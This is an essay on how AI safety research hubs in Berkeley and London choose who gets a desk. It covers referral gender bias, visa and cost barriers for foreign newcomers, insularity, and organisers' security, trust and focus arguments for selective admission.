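| Men choose men 85 per cent of the time, women choose women 50 per cent | 75% | 77% |
| Swedish preferences, but 2.6 interested men for every woman | 76% | 80% |

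Men could also have more influence because they recommend more people, or because the recommendations that count come from a small group of senior men. If men and women each recommended their own gender 75 per cent of the time, each man would have to make nearly five times as many recommendations as each woman to keep the male share at 71 per cent. That seems unlikely among ordinary members of a hub, but much more plausible if only well-known researchers' opinions matter. MATS had 12 male mentors for every female mentor in winter 2023–24. If those mentors made all the recommendations, 71 per cent of the people they recommended would be men, even if each mentor favoured their own gender no more than Swedish business students do.

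The remaining possibility is that men favour their own gender more strongly than women do, but the evidence is mixed. In a 2012 American survey that Rubineau and Fernandez cite, 71 per cent of men's most recent referrals were men and 69 per cent of women's were women, which is practically equal. In a laboratory experiment described in *Gender Bias in Job Referrals*, Beugnot and Peterle gave people gender-balanced networks and found that women tended to favour women while men paid little attention to gender, a pattern that would help women.

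Other studies point the other way. Beaman et al. (2018) recruited for a job in Malawi by asking applicants to refer others. Men referred few women under every payment scheme, while women referred women at about the rate women applied on their own. In Canada, male doctors had 32 per cent greater odds of referring surgical patients to a surgeon of their own gender, compared with 1.6 per cent for female doctors, according to Scimex's *Male doctors favour male surgeons when they refer patients for surgery*. The Canadian result is only suggestive, because referring a patient to a surgeon is different from vouching for a job applicant.

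Records from real employers also show both effects. Rubineau and Fernandez used data from three workplaces to calculate that referrals were moving a mostly female bank call centre further from gender parity but moving a large multinational firm closer to it. *Network Recruitment and the Glass Ceiling* (Fernandez and Rubineau, 2019) found that referrals at two companies reduced segregation overall but disadvantaged women more at higher levels. *Job Market Inequality* reports that firms rely more on referrals when an employee's performance is hard to monitor, and that women get fewer interviews and job offers as a result because their professional networks are weaker. Research is hard to monitor, and many AI safety posts are senior, so the field resembles the cases in which referrals hurt women.

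More recommendations from women could offset some of this. Rubineau and Fernandez (2013) showed in *Missing Links* that an employer can undo most of the segregating effect by changing who refers. But in the example with 2.6 interested men per woman, their later formula implies that women would have to pass on openings 2.6 times as often as men just to match the result of open applications. This would be a lot of unpaid work for a few women.

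### Credentials, career changes and social ease

It is harder to tell whether people without elite or technical credentials are at a disadvantage, because selective programmes reject nearly everyone. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years and that getting in is now almost as hard as getting into Harvard. A rejected applicant who didn't attend a famous university therefore can't easily tell whether attending one would have helped.

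Knowing the people who choose applicants can make up for missing credentials. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that a stranger's application meant "now I have to vet you", whereas someone already known was "just so much easier". Vetting strangers does take more work, but favoring acquaintances makes the same gap in a résumé a bigger problem for outsiders, who have to make up for it in a written application.

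Conventional credentials don't guarantee entry either. The Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, normally admits authors who have gained significant trust from existing members, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, has described safety researchers outside universities who saw no need to publish in mainstream venues because everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. An accomplished academic from another part of machine learning could therefore be as much of an outsider as a self-taught engineer. However, the first example concerns a website rather than an office, and neither example shows that a hub has turned such a person away.

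There is even less evidence about mid-career professionals. The designer had worked full-time on AI products for a couple of years before discovering AI safety, and complained that men who hadn't finished university were getting places. But hubs make some effort to include people in mid-career, since Constellation takes short-term visitors from other industries. The main obstacle may be practical, because a three-month fellowship is easier to fit between university and a first job than around a mortgage, a team to manage and children at school.

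Experienced outsiders do sometimes get prominent jobs. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, hired John Sherman, who had spent decades in television and video production, as its director of public engagement. It parted ways with Sherman a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of Sherman talking about burning down AI labs. Sherman expressed regret for the language. An employer could conclude that it should hire people it already knows, or just that it should review a candidate's public statements, such as podcasts, before hiring them.

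Oliver Habryka admitted giving in to pressure to keep socially awkward people out of the Lightcone Offices. No one has made a comparable admission about the hubs open today, and nobody seems to have measured whether they have the same problem. Berg and colleagues asked alignment researchers about their personality traits, but a survey of people already in the field can't show who failed to get in.

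Hubs have a better reason to consider a candidate's social manner than their gender or university, since much of a hub's value comes from conversation. But a person who is shy at a party can be excellent at explaining an experiment to a colleague. Staff who meet candidates mainly at social events will tend to mistake shyness for an inability to discuss research.

### Political and intellectual sameness

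Some critics worry more about which ideas the field never hears than about who loses a career. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked what mistakes the field had made. Eight thought the field was too insular. FAR.AI, which runs one of the Berkeley hubs, published the results, so the complaint has reached the organisers.

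The eight meant different things. Two regretted the field's poor relations with AI ethics, whose researchers study harms such as discrimination. Another two wanted more contact with universities, two thought that computer scientists undervalued other disciplines, and two disliked jargon that puts newcomers off. Ajeya Cotra criticised some groups for keeping results secret. Holly Elmore suspected that the insularity was deliberate, and that rationalists wanted to work only with people who shared their views. Asked the same question, four interviewees said that many people in the field defer too much to a few leading thinkers.

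McLean's numbers are minimums, because the questions were open-ended and nobody had to comment on insularity. McLean also warned that the sample was not representative, and nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which interviewees often criticised. The complaints are about the whole field, and none in McLean's summary is about a hub's admissions.

McLean also found more disagreement among the interviewees than expected, which is evidence against sameness in the field. Seven thought that the first human-level AI would resemble current language models, while four expected something quite different. Nine criticised the field's reliance on abstract arguments by its best-known thinkers. McLean had deliberately looked for a range of opinions, so the interviews probably exaggerate the variety. Still, they show that a person can disagree with the standard views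 and be a respected expert in the field.

According to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, alignment researchers generally did not think that existing research agendas covered the full range of plausible approaches. They were also very accurate at predicting which approaches their colleagues found promising. Researchers who know the consensus that well may avoid projects they expect to be unpopular.

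Transformer's article on insularity argues that the field is insular partly because funders and researchers live and work in the same few buildings in a few cities, where they may mistake groupthink for truth. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which makes its criticism of the funding network more credible than a rival's would be. The article's main example is the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer AI models. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blamed the subject's popularity on the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers in natural language processing, an older field that also studies language models, complained that newcomers kept rediscovering existing methods.

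If those researchers are right, insularity wastes time. Counting how often safety papers repeat earlier work without citing it could test this. However, the example doesn't show that shared offices are to blame, since online discussion, available mentors or money might also lead researchers to follow a fashion. Google DeepMind later pulled back from some of its interpretability work, so insiders can change course.

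Transformer's second article, about "normies", extends the criticism, arguing that the field excluded ordinary people by design and now lacks political support. It relies partly on McLean's interviews, so the two should not count as independent evidence of insularity. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, replies in the article that a popular movement might drop extinction risk in favour of causes with wider appeal, and could damage the experts' credibility. This is a reasonable argument against turning AI safety into a mass movement, but not against a hub admitting a labour economist or a sceptical computer scientist.

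Another critic, who accepts the main arguments about AI risk, argues that Berkeley's leading circles are so uniformly left-leaning that people can lose friends for treating a conservative as a peer. The critic thinks classical liberals and conservatives who care about the rule of law should be natural allies of AI safety because they already fear unaccountable central power. The critic's main evidence is an online discussion about moving MIRI's headquarters. In about 160 comments, participants considered ticks, mosquitoes and walkability, but hardly anyone asked which kinds of people they would stop meeting.

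The critic describes this as an outside view based mostly on public discussion, with a little personal experience, and gives no example of a hub rejecting somebody for their politics. Local election results show that conservatives are rare in the area, but people in the offices may have different politics from their neighbours. Conservatives may also choose not to move to Berkeley, so even a neutral admissions process could produce a left-leaning office. The field has since made more effort to reach politicians. In February 2026 two of MIRI's leaders met Bernie Sanders at its Berkeley office, but he is a left-wing senator, and the critic thought the field lacked conservative allies.

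If hubs do narrow the range of views, their own members also lose chances to learn. In the American coworking study, start-ups learned the most from neighbours who were different from them and with whom they socialised. McLean noted that people in the field share many of their ideas only in person, for instance over lunch at a shared office, and never write them down. Sceptics outside the hubs can't correct mistakes in arguments they haven't heard.

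## Newcomers who live far from Berkeley and London

Much of the advice that ES and Vaidehi gave newcomers in 2022 is useless to someone in Nairobi or São Paulo, because group-house dinners, hikes and a climbing chat only help people who are already in Berkeley. Guest access has the same limit, since a friend with a keycard can only bring in someone who is in town.

Distance mostly worsens a problem that selective admission already creates. Hubs and employers trust people who have watched a candidate work, and a newcomer usually has to be in the same city for that to happen. Someone who lives in Oakland can go to an event, make no impression and try again next month for the price of a train ticket. Someone from abroad has to pay for flights and rent before anybody knows them, and may only be able to afford one attempt.

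An editor with 15 years' experience in Russian-language media, who moved to the United States and tried to enter AI safety in mid-career, described the barriers as interlocking. A mid-career immigrant may have a foreign degree that employers discount, few contacts, a family to support and little spare time, all at once, so removing one barrier achieves little. A travel grant, for example, doesn't help a parent who can't leave a paid job for three months. The editor thought that publishing a good project could help offset a discounted degree, but that individuals could do much less about a lack of money or contacts.

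The editor also described a disadvantage of working in a second language. AI safety researchers tend to like writing that states its assumptions and how confident the author is. People trained elsewhere may show authority by drawing many sources together, and readers can mistake that difference in style for weaker reasoning. If the editor is right, the disadvantage is probably largest where admission depends on conversation, as with LISA's assessment of "cultural fit", and smaller where it depends on a coding test.

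### What three months in Berkeley costs

Suppose a newcomer without a fellowship rents a studio in Berkeley for three months. Rentometer's *Average Rent in Berkeley, CA* (2026) puts the average studio rent at $2,240 a month in late November, or $6,720 for the stay. RentCafe's *Berkeley, CA Rental Market Trends* (2026) puts it at $2,653 a month in May, or $7,959 for the stay. The other amounts in this budget are rough assumptions for a frugal visitor who takes a long flight to get there.

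| Cost over three months | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Studio rent | $6,720 | $7,959 |
| Return flight | $900 | $1,600 |
| Food | $1,500 | $2,100 |
| Insurance, phone and local transport | $600 | $1,200 |
| Total | $9,720 | $12,859 |

The visitor also needs a deposit. One Berkeley studio on a housing site run by Northeastern University requires $1,725, which is refundable but must be paid upfront. Someone saving $300 a month would need around three years to pay for the trip. If they earn $1,500 a month at home and have to take unpaid leave, they also lose $4,500 in wages.

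A quarter of Rentometer's average rent for a home with four or more bedrooms is about $1,470 a month, so sharing a house could save about $2,300 over the stay. But these averages are mostly for ordinary leases, and a furnished room for three months may well cost more, which could erase the saving.

None of this money buys a desk. FAR.Labs hosts accepted applicants free for up to four weeks, and after that a newcomer may be working in cafés and libraries. People who can afford this live on savings, a partner's income or help from family. As the editor observed, such support is a kind of subsidy, and a field that relies on it will partly select for people who have it.

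A short trip costs far less. In Manifund's *Career transition in 2025 to pursue AI, particularly AI safety research/engineering*, a newcomer with a paper accepted at a conference workshop asked for about $1,500 they could not afford themselves, made up of $600 for flights, $700 for accommodation and $200 for food. A funder could pay for six to eight such trips for the price of three months in Berkeley. In the Harvard experiment, spending a single evening in the same room made researchers more likely to apply for a grant together, so a few days at the right event might be better value than a long stay without a desk. But a few days would be a poor substitute for three months of working alongside someone who can later write a reference.

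### What the funded programmes cover

Constellation's Visiting Fellowship would cover most of these costs, because it pays for travel, housing, and weekday lunches and dinners. On the same assumptions, a fellow would still need roughly $1,400 to $2,300 for other meals and incidental expenses. Constellation also provides a desk and offers guidance on visas. It welcomes international applicants and particularly encourages women and underrepresented minorities to apply. It can sometimes arrange a paid residency, or help find funding, for people who cannot afford to come without a stipend.

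The fellowship is only for people who already work full-time in or near the field, which excludes most newcomers. Fellows can arrive late or leave early if they attend most of the programme, but they cannot take part remotely, because Constellation regards meeting the people in the building as one of the main benefits.

In a recruitment notice, Constellation described the more than 100 researchers who came through the fellowship in 2024 as "from around the world". Constellation does not appear to have published an acceptance rate or a breakdown by country. The phrase could describe a group with dozens of people from Africa and Asia, or one that was nearly all American and European.

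Constellation has featured five of its 2024 fellows on its website, all of whom had ties to established institutions. Jaime Sevilla directed Epoch AI, which studies trends in machine learning. Sarah Schwettmann was a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Alan Chan was at GovAI and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. Alex Mallen worked with the research group EleutherAI during the fellowship, and Aishwarya Saxena has a doctorate from Berkeley's law school. Organisations naturally feature impressive people, so the other 95 or more fellows may have been less well connected. Still, the examples suggest that the programme is better at bringing known researchers to Berkeley than at finding unknown ones.

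The Astra Fellowship is a more realistic hope for a newcomer. Constellation set the 2026 stipend at $8,400 a month for five months, or $42,000 in total. Over three months, a fellow receives $25,200, roughly double the higher estimate of what the self-funded visitor spends, as well as a mentor and a desk. If a reviewer slightly preferred one of two applicants of nearly equal ability, the other could have to spend their savings to get a much worse version of the same experience.

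### Visas for visiting researchers

Many foreigners who have money and an invitation still need permission to enter the country. A B-1 business visa is the simplest route into the United States for a short research visit. Citizens of some countries, including most of western Europe, can instead use an online authorisation called ESTA, which allows the same activities.

According to the US State Department's *FACT SHEET*, B-1 visitors may do independent research, attend conferences and consult business associates. They may not receive a salary from an American source for their services, but an American organisation can pay their reasonable travel and living expenses. The Visiting Fellowship, which covers expenses and pays no stipend, looks fairly compatible with these rules.

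Visiting fellows keep their existing jobs, but the department's list of permitted activities does not mention working a foreign job while in the United States. The department tells people whose plans are not clearly on the list to apply for a more suitable visa. It may also matter who benefits from the research. Immihelp, an unofficial immigration guide, advises that an independent researcher can use a business visa only if the results will not benefit the American institution. A fellow who writes a paper with a Berkeley research group, which is roughly the fellowship's purpose, might have trouble meeting that condition.

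The length of the stay is also a problem. Thomas Jefferson University's *Department's Guide to Visa Sponsorship* gives 90 days as the limit for visits without a visa, so a fellowship from 1 September to 30 November is one day too long. Anyone who wants to stay the full six months needs a visa.

The main alternative is the J-1 exchange visa. Short-term scholars can stay up to six months and research scholars between three weeks and five years, according to the US Forest Service's *Program Categories & Time Limitations*. East Carolina University's *Categories of the Exchange Visitor Visa* lists universities, corporate research facilities, libraries and similar institutions as places where research scholars can work. Immihelp recommends a J-1 or a work visa for researchers who receive American pay. Astra fellows receive $8,400 a month, which is hard to describe as an expense allowance, so they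 would probably need one of these visas. A J-1 visitor must have an approved sponsor, so a newcomer can't use this visa to spend a few months in Berkeley looking for a host.

The United States restricted entry for citizens of 19 countries in June 2025 and extended the restrictions to 39 countries on 1 January 2026. According to the US State Department's *Suspension of Visa Issuance to Foreign Nationals* (2026), the suspension covers business visitor and exchange visas for citizens of 38 of these countries, with narrow exceptions. Citizens of 19 of them, including Iran, Sudan and Myanmar, are barred from nearly every kind of visa. Citizens of the other 19, including Nigeria, Senegal, Tanzania and Venezuela, are barred from visitor, student, exchange and immigrant visas. People who held a valid visa on 1 January 2026 can still use it, and dual citizens can apply with a passport from an unaffected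 country.

A Nigerian researcher could in principle still get a temporary work visa, because the partial suspension does not cover these. But an American employer normally has to file a petition, and few will do so for someone they have never met. Newcomers who hoped to make contacts by visiting now usually need an employer to sponsor them first.

The travel ban was still in effect on 1 September 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump’s Travel Ban and Visa Pause, by Country*. In August, a federal judge had struck down a separate measure, a pause on immigrant visas for 75 countries. Fonseca (2026), in *US Visa Curbs on Cubans Remain in Force*, confirmed in November that this ruling had not restored visitor or student visas for Cubans.

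Other applicants now have to post a bond, a requirement the US government began testing in August 2025 and made permanent a year later. The State Department's *Countries Subject to Visa Bonds* (2026) lists 50 countries whose citizens must deposit $10,000, $15,000 or $20,000 to get a B-1 or tourist visa. A consular officer sets the amount at the interview, and travellers get the money back if they obey the terms and leave on time. Fredrikson, a law firm, counts 30 African countries among the 50.

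All 19 countries under the partial ban are also on the bond list, but paying the bond doesn't lift the ban, according to the legal news site Mondaq, so it doesn't help their citizens. For people from the other 31 countries on the list, including Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Nepal, Tunisia and Uganda, whether they can afford a visit depends on the bond. A self-funded visitor from Kampala would need about $21,000 to $35,000 in cash upfront, including the deposit on a studio, although they would eventually get most of the extra money back.

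A hub could solve this problem fairly cheaply, since the State Department lets a third party post the bond. Posting $15,000 for six months would cost the hub $375 in forgone interest at 5 per cent a year, and the hub would risk losing the money if the visitor broke the terms. Bonds do not apply to exchange or work visas, according to Columbia University's *B-1/B-2 Visa Bonds* (2026), so a researcher sponsored for one of those visas can avoid them.

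The rules for exchange visitors have also changed. Many could previously stay for as long as their programme lasted, but the Department of Homeland Security's *Trump Administration Issues Final Rule to End Foreign Student Visa Abuse* (2026) announced fixed periods of admission. The University of Washington's *DHS Publishes Final Rule Replacing Duration of Status* gives 15 September 2026 as the starting date. Visitors who need longer must either leave or apply to the immigration service for an extension. This should make little difference to a three-month visit, but it adds another application for a fellow who wants to stay longer to work on a project.

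These changes affect countries very unevenly. India, Brazil, Mexico, Kenya and South Africa are not on the travel ban or the bond list, so their citizens face the ordinary visa process and the cost of the trip. A Nigerian may now be unable to take up a place on a Berkeley programme unless it has a remote version. London is an alternative for some people who cannot get to California, but joining a hub there still means leaving home.

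### Local groups and remote programmes

Newcomers who stay home don't have to pay a hub city's rent or get a visa, but they still face a shortage of jobs. In one survey, 37 people in Australia and New Zealand rated how much various obstacles had limited them on a five-point scale. Of these, 17 already worked in AI safety and 20 hoped to. The lack of well-paid local jobs scored 3.11, the lack of mentorship 3.03, and confusion about how much they needed to learn 2.72. People pursuing governance careers reported more trouble with jobs and money than those pursuing technical ones.

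Two thirds of the respondents often or sometimes felt lonely or disconnected while pursuing an AI safety career, and 83 per cent at least sometimes had negative feelings such as self-doubt. Most people trying to enter a competitive field probably doubt themselves sometimes, and there was no matching group in Berkeley for comparison. The survey's author also ran an organisation that aimed to remove these barriers. The complaint about local jobs is more informative, because a friendlier admissions process at a hub would not create jobs in Auckland.

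Australia and New Zealand are rich, English-speaking countries, and the United States has put neither on its travel ban or bond list. Newcomers in poorer countries are likely to have a harder time, though a survey this small can't show how much harder. In *Working in AI safety policy from a third world country*, lamparita (2026), who comes from Latin America, observed that many influential policy jobs require American citizenship and asked whether migrating was necessary to make a big difference. A desk at Constellation or an introduction to the right person would not help someone without citizenship get those jobs. A technical researcher in the same city would have better prospects, since plenty of technical work requires only a computer and a grant.

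Local groups can at least provide company. One person who responded to the Australian survey's findings had benefited most from a relaxed video call about once a month, because they saw the same people repeatedly. A local group can offer that regular contact in person, and members may read each other's drafts. But it usually lacks anyone senior enough to mentor them or whose recommendation a London employer would recognise. A few places do better, such as Sydney, where Lyptus Research has a large grant from one of Manifund's regrantors.

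Online events have a similar weakness. The Russian-language editor thought that livestreams gave remote participants the talks, which were already the easiest part to get, but left out the corridor conversations that lead to work. The Harvard experiment partly supports this, since meeting in person led to more joint applications than a booklet of contact details alone. An online event with small discussion groups might provide some of the benefit of meeting in person, but a livestream almost certainly doesn't.

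Remote fellowships are more promising because they come with a mentor. In 2026 OpenAI opened a safety fellowship for outside researchers, running from September to February. According to AI Safety Tracker's *OpenAI Safety Fellowship 2026*, fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing support and mentorship, and can work either at Constellation or remotely. A fellow who stays in Lagos would miss the lunches at Constellation but could still finish with a paper and a reference from someone at a leading AI company.

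This programme also comes close to the comparison needed to measure what an office adds, because its fellows work in different places but have mentors from the same employer and the same kind of support. Their later jobs and co-authors would be worth recording. The comparison would be imperfect, since fellows who move to Berkeley may be more ambitious or have fewer family ties than those who stay home. If the remote fellows still did about as well, it would be hard to justify requiring people to attend other programmes in person.

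### Whether distance improves thinking

Some insiders think newcomers who stay away are missing less than they suppose, and may even be better off. In October 2022, Oliver Habryka wrote that many people in AI alignment found it hard to think clearly in the social environment of the time. Many had told Habryka that their thinking improved after they left Berkeley or distanced themselves socially from the core of the community. Several people Habryka had once considered promising now actively wanted to stay away.

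This may be because people who eat lunch together every day hear the same arguments and learn which opinions will make them look foolish. In the messages that Lightcone published, Ben Pace complained that discussion of alignment too often came down to a choice between Paul Christiano's views and Eliezer Yudkowsky's. Pace also thought that anyone who showed some intelligent thought was quickly treated as a great researcher whom newcomers should learn from, when people should mostly think for themselves. Someone far away has less reason to care about these opinions and reputations.

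But the evidence is thin, because Habryka was relaying what people had said about themselves and admitted not knowing whether their work had become more productive. Habryka also suspected that some of this gloom was ordinary discomfort at watching a familiar community become more professional. People who have just left a stressful place often feel they are thinking better, and they may be right, but they are poor judges of their own output.

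The people Habryka described had been insiders before they left. They kept their contacts and reputations, and they had spent years discussing which problems mattered. A newcomer who has never been to Berkeley has none of these advantages, and may spend months on an idea that someone there could have shown to be flawed over lunch.

Living far away does not guarantee independence either. Habryka reported that influential people had privately asked for the removal of LessWrong posts on subjects such as whether OpenAI took alignment seriously, or for action against the posts' authors. None of them had argued against the posts in the comments. A researcher in Buenos Aires who follows the field through LessWrong would be exposed to much the same pressure and, without friends in Berkeley, might never learn about it.

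Pace's account of the Lightcone Offices offers outsiders some reassurance. Pace saw few new projects come out of collaborations there, except between people who already had a long history together. Proximity alone evidently did less than the organisers hoped, so some of the people who never got a desk may not have missed many collaborations.

Users of Constellation have been much more enthusiastic. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, called it the only place that had ever felt to him like a team of very clever people giving everything to meaningful work. Jaime Sevilla praised the lunch discussions. Constellation chose these comments for its own website, so they are weak evidence of what the average visitor thinks. But Levine works on the other side of the country and Sevilla came as a visiting fellow, so neither needed a permanent place in Berkeley to benefit. Researchers who spend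 a few months at a hub and then a long period at home might gain the contacts and still feel free to disagree with them. Constellation already limits visiting fellows to six months in any two years, which encourages this pattern.

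## Why organisers keep admission selective: security, trust and focus

Organisers of AI safety hubs and their defenders mostly cite security, trust and focus as reasons not to give desks to anyone in the field on a first-come, first-served basis. Hubs have put some of these reasons in writing, while others come from sympathisers or from the organisers of selective conferences. The reasons support different practices, and a good reason to control who enters the building may not justify choosing people through friends.

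### Attacks on people who work in AI

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set fire to an outside gate. Authorities allege that the attacker was a 20-year-old man who had travelled from Texas to kill Altman, and that less than an hour later he went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that the suspect had written about "our impending extinction". Officers found kerosene, incendiary devices and a document that advocated killing the heads of AI companies and their investors, according to Local News Matters (2026). The document listed names and addresses that supposedly belonged to several of them. Nobody was hurt, and prosecutors charged the man with attempted murder.

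Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) describes a second attack on Altman's house within days and growing fear of copycats. The previous November, OpenAI had locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat. *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices* reports that staff received three pictures of the suspect and were told to take off their badges when they left the building and to avoid clothes with the company's logo.

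The target in these cases was OpenAI or its chief executive, but hub organisers also have reason to worry. Constellation brings people from dozens of organisations, including AI companies, into one building, and an angry stranger may not care whether someone works on a company's products or on making them safer. An attack there could injure many of the field's leading researchers at once.

This argument justifies locked doors, identity checks, cameras and an emergency plan, and Constellation seems to have most of these. It expects its facilities staff to help with access control, camera monitoring, badges and visitor check-in. Its Security & Safety Lead reports to a director responsible for everything from cybersecurity to food safety. The director's duties, as listed in the job notice, include setting security standards for a "high-trust, high-traffic environment" but not choosing members.

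AI companies also hire security professionals. Mother Jones' *After the Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) reports that OpenAI was advertising four corporate security jobs the day after the attack, including one for a risk analyst with counterintelligence experience. It also cites a report on executive protection in which the top tenth of corporate spenders average $1.2 million a year. A small hub can't afford that, and might reasonably treat admitting only familiar people as a cheap substitute. Cost is a weaker justification for Constellation, which offers the director alone $180,000 to $240,000 a year.

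Choosing people by reputation protects a hub only against dangerous people who would otherwise have got in. It doesn't stop an attacker who never applies, such as someone who turns up with a petrol bomb at four in the morning. A test of commitment to the cause might not help much either, because the suspect in the Altman case apparently shared the fear of extinction that brings many people to the hubs. Transformer reports that he had posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development and that condemned the attack. If those messages contained warning signs, anyone could have found them, including hub staff who didn't know him.

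People who know each other well can also miss warning signs. A co-founder of Stop AI, another protest group, disappeared after allegedly assaulting one of its leaders during an argument in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). An adviser to the group later wrote about not having expected him to go so far. One case doesn't prove that personal knowledge is useless, and colleagues will sometimes notice a change that no background check would reveal. But relying on personal knowledge as the main defence against violence would be a mistake.

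Transformer's article makes nearly the opposite argument, that secrecy adds to the danger. It argues that the field worked behind closed doors for so long that lobbyists, populists and radicalised individuals filled the vacuum, and suggests that political organising gives angry people something better to do. That may be true of the public at large, but it is a weak argument for opening up office space, because hardly any of the people who are furious about AI want to work from an office in Berkeley. The suspect already belonged to an open online community, and it did not stop him.

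### Protecting unpublished work

Selection makes more sense as a way to protect information. Some people who work at hubs are employees of AI companies and know things their employers have not announced. Others have unpublished results, or have found a weakness in a model that its developer hasn't fixed yet. Even if the doors have badge readers, a visitor who has been given a badge could overhear this information at lunch.

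LISA's organisers gave this argument as one of their reasons for not relying on an ordinary rented office. It is a good reason not to share a floor with unrelated companies, but a weaker reason to exclude an unknown safety researcher, who may be just as discreet as a well-known one.

A rough calculation shows how much selection can achieve. Suppose a secret circulates among all 200 people who use a hub in a week, and each of them independently has a 1 per cent chance of passing it on to somebody who shouldn't hear it. The chance that at least one does so is

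1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87 per cent

If careful vetting halves each person's chance of leaking, to 0.5 per cent, the risk of a leak is still about 63 per cent. If the hub does no extra vetting but only ten people hear the secret, the risk falls to about 10 per cent. In a building this size, telling fewer people therefore protects a secret much better than vetting everyone who is admitted. These probabilities are invented, and leaks probably aren't independent of one another, but the conclusion holds under quite large changes in the numbers.

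Organisations with real secrets therefore need private rooms, separate networks and a habit of not discussing certain things in shared spaces, regardless of who else works there. Constellation's *IT Lead* makes one person at the hub responsible for risk assessment, security audits, threat monitoring, rules on data and devices, and meeting any contractual security requirements, so an organisation with sensitive work may be able to insist on protections of its own.

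Guests also make the security argument harder to defend. Members of the Lightcone Offices often brought guests, and Constellation hosts hundreds of short visits a year. A hub that admits so many visitors can't easily claim that one more researcher would endanger its secrets merely because nobody there knows them. It could fairly reply that a guest comes for a day with a host who is responsible for them, whereas a member comes every day and gradually learns what everyone is working on.

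### Candour and keeping out people who have done harm

Much of the useful talk at a hub isn't secret, but people would still rather not see it repeated. A researcher may want to tell a colleague that an admired paper is wrong, that a funder has poor judgement, or that their own employer is ignoring a danger. They will probably keep quiet if a listener might post it online. Newcomers lose out too, since hearing frank doubts about whether their project can work could save them a year. Organisers can learn whether a candidate keeps confidences from someone who has known them for a long time, but not from an application form.

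Constellation comes close to this argument when it says that a permanent workspace fosters trust by giving relationships time to develop. But if people build trust by sharing an office for months, a hub can't fairly require it before they arrive. It could admit new people for a trial period, and members could save their most delicate opinions for people they had got to know, as they would anywhere else.

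A hub must also be able to exclude people who have hurt others, as Lightcone's admission tests allowed. Victims often don't want to complain publicly, so an organiser with many contacts may hear about a pattern of behaviour that an online search would miss. Members could reasonably be angry if an office ignored such warnings to treat every applicant alike.

This justifies asking around about applicants, keeping a list of people who may not enter, and removing someone quickly if necessary, as LISA's rules allow. None of these measures requires an insider to vouch for everyone else. Probably the best argument for preferring familiar people is that a clean record means more for someone the community has known for ten years than for a stranger, because nobody would have heard anything about the stranger either way. That argument depends on the community noticing bad behaviour and being willing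 to act on it when the person is popular, rich or well connected.

The case of Sam Bankman-Fried, the FTX founder whom a jury convicted of fraud, suggests that the community did not always notice untrustworthy people. One of the people who ran the Lightcone Offices later wrote that Bankman-Fried would have got an invitation if the offices had existed five years earlier and he had asked. By this account, his good standing came not only from money but also from his years around effective altruism, his sophisticated ethical views, and his success in persuading respected people to work with him and fund him. Asked how the offices could contribute to a similar catastrophe, the same organiser imagined a clever, charismatic person with terrible ethics getting in through good standing and then recruiting people there, who would believe they were helping the world.

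### When personal trust makes a system easier to exploit

*EA is too reliant on personal connections* (2022), an essay published about two months before FTX collapsed, describes how hiring through personal connections can leave an organisation without safeguards. An employer who hires a friend, or a friend of a friend, can quickly trust that person to share the organisation's values. This is useful when decisions are important and mistakes take years to show. If it works several times, the employer starts to run the whole organisation on the assumption that everyone shares those values, without checks. Then, when someone who doesn't share them joins, nothing limits the damage. According to the essay, the same applies to funders and the people they fund, and to leaders and their followers.

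Personal ties also make criticism harder. People are slower to see faults in the ideas of those they like, and reluctant to point out the faults they do see because they don't want to be unkind. A hub whose members trust one another could therefore still lack the frank discussion that trust was supposed to produce.

The writer held these views weakly and drew mostly on personal experience among people who work on existential risk. The writer was least sure that effective altruism relies on personal connections more than other fields do, and illustrated the comparison by asking how many physicists live in a group house with the person who evaluates their grants, but was much surer that these harms appear at some level of reliance.

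One reader replied that most big philanthropy depends on inside contacts even more than effective altruism does. Academic funders rely less on contacts, but mainly because they favour people with credentials from elite institutions, which also shuts people out. In effective altruism, a stranger could sometimes attract attention and money just by posting something useful on a forum. This is a fair point about funding, but it is less reassuring about offices, because a good forum post doesn't directly get anyone a desk.

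Another reader thought the essay undervalued shared values. The reader argued that organisations drift towards ordinary behaviour unless they deliberately guard against it, and that hiring outsiders to satisfy critics would lead to more bad hires. The writer replied that sharing values is different from sharing friends, and that employers should make fewer bad hires if they looked for evidence that a candidate cares about the mission instead of relying on "my friend is friends with this person". The writer had joined a nonprofit concerned with existential risk while holding the movement's values but not belonging to its community.

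The distinction matters at a hub because people can learn to imitate the signs of shared values. At the Lightcone Offices, curiosity about research was hard to tell from an interest in rewards, and Ben Pace thought some newcomers had come because they noticed how much money and help the community gave out "in a very high-trust way". Pace also recalled someone from another field who, after less than a year in the community, listed biological risk as an area of expertise at a conference. An office that relies more on trust also gives greater rewards to people who are good at seeming trustworthy. A detailed explanation of a candidate's own work is harder to fake than signs of shared values.

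### Scarce desks and scarcer attention

Focus is the reason hub organisers give most openly for selective admission. LISA aims to balance growing a diverse community against keeping an office with a "cohesive, research-focused, and mission-aligned identity". Even pleasant, well-meaning people can make an office worse for those trying to work if they come to chat, look for a job or promote a start-up.

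Free desks and meals also attract people who mainly want those perks. After the Lightcone Offices closed, one of their organisers argued that giving people resources usually produces nothing, or noise, or more of whatever they already had reasons to do. The organiser thought free office space was worthwhile only where teams were already doing good work. This supports checking that applicants have a serious project, including well-connected applicants, who can be drawn by the perks too.

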